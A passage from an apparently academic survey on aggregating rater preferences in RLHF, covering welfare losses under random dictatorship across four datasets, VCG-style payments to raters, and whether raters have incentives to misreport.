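Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare would be lost under random dictatorship in four sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as life years gained and time spent waiting. In the second, 19 people involved in a food charity each made 45 choices about which organisation should get a donation. The third contains comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 annotators. The fourth comes from Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a vehicle should spare. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and compared random dictatorship with the policy that maximises total welfare.

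| Domain | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side. The loss is greatest where people agree least. A randomly drawn person sides with the majority in about 83% of kidney choices but only about 70% of trolley choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so following one person can leave others with negative welfare, and in theory the loss has no upper limit. In the worst cases, a few people care intensely about something and almost everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, but that pattern did not appear in these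 data.

The last column of the table shows how often the fitted preferences predicted choices that the researchers had held back, for a sample of participants in some domains. For trolley problems, the figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the welfare estimate there rests on weak evidence about what people want. All four estimates also add up people's log-odds as if they were measured in a common unit.

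When people chose very consistently, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than either the welfare-maximising policy or pooled RLHF. For language-model answers, though, all three left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Requiring a minimum level of welfare for everyone could prevent this, but it lowered average welfare. A small number of annotators accounted for most of that drop.

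### Paying for influence

Charging raters money can keep their reports honest while still counting how strongly they prefer each answer. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the developer picks the answer with the highest total reported value and charges each rater for the loss that her report imposes on the others.

If the gaps of 2, 3 and 1 in the earlier three-rater example are in dollars, rater 1 no longer gains by claiming 20. A would win, but she would pay $4, the other two raters' combined loss, for a change worth $2 to her. If A really is worth $20 more to her than B, she pays the same $4 and comes out $16 ahead. When everyone is honest, B wins and rater 2 pays $1, because without her A would have won by $2 to $1.

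When raters are charged, a rich rater can afford more influence than a poor one who cares just as much, as with willingness-to-pay data. Developers usually pay raters rather than charge them, but they could cover the charges with a flat fee that doesn't depend on what raters report.

Wojtowicz and colleagues compute a related quantity, the change in each person's welfare when training includes a particular rater's data. They call it the counterpart of these charges but do not propose collecting money. Haoran Sun and colleagues (2024) apply mechanism design directly to fine-tuning on several parties' reward models. Payments seem more practical for companies or other organisations that share a model than for thousands of individual raters.

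### Do raters have a reason to lie?

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are very many possible answers and the output is a scoring function rather than a single winner. They suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases cause more trouble than strategic raters.

Their first argument is stronger against some kinds of misreporting than others. The rater who ruined the outcome for ten others had to know their weights, the features of both answers and the training method. A crowdworker who sees a few dozen pairs knows none of this, but she can exaggerate without it. If she always picks her preferred answer, or always marks her preference as strong, she gains influence under any rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences, however many answers there are. A scoring function does not protect the developer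 either, because training raises the probability of whatever scores highly.

The stronger argument is that someone paid per comparison to judge answers for a model she may never use has little to gain from steering it, and more to gain from working quickly. Users, political groups and companies have a stake in how a model behaves, so misreporting becomes a bigger problem when a developer invites them to give feedback. Developers competing on a public leaderboard have an even clearer motive to misreport. If several parties each supply a language model as a rater, any of them could exaggerate its preferences simply by lowering its model's temperature.

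Honest raters can give misleading answers too. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that responses often fail to reflect genuine preferences. They cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people can answer without having an opinion, form preferences on the spot, or interpret the same question differently. These failures are common in judgements about values, so the researchers want developers to establish what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them. A strategyproof rule would not help, because it only removes raters' incentive to misstate preferences they already have.

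Methods for handling mistakes are also unlikely to catch strategic raters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats labels distorted by bias, ambiguity or lack of training as occasional outliers, and fits the reward model so that they have less effect. A careless rater's labels clash with one another or with everyone else's, but a strategic rater can choose consistently on every pair, so her labels may look more reliable than an honest person's.
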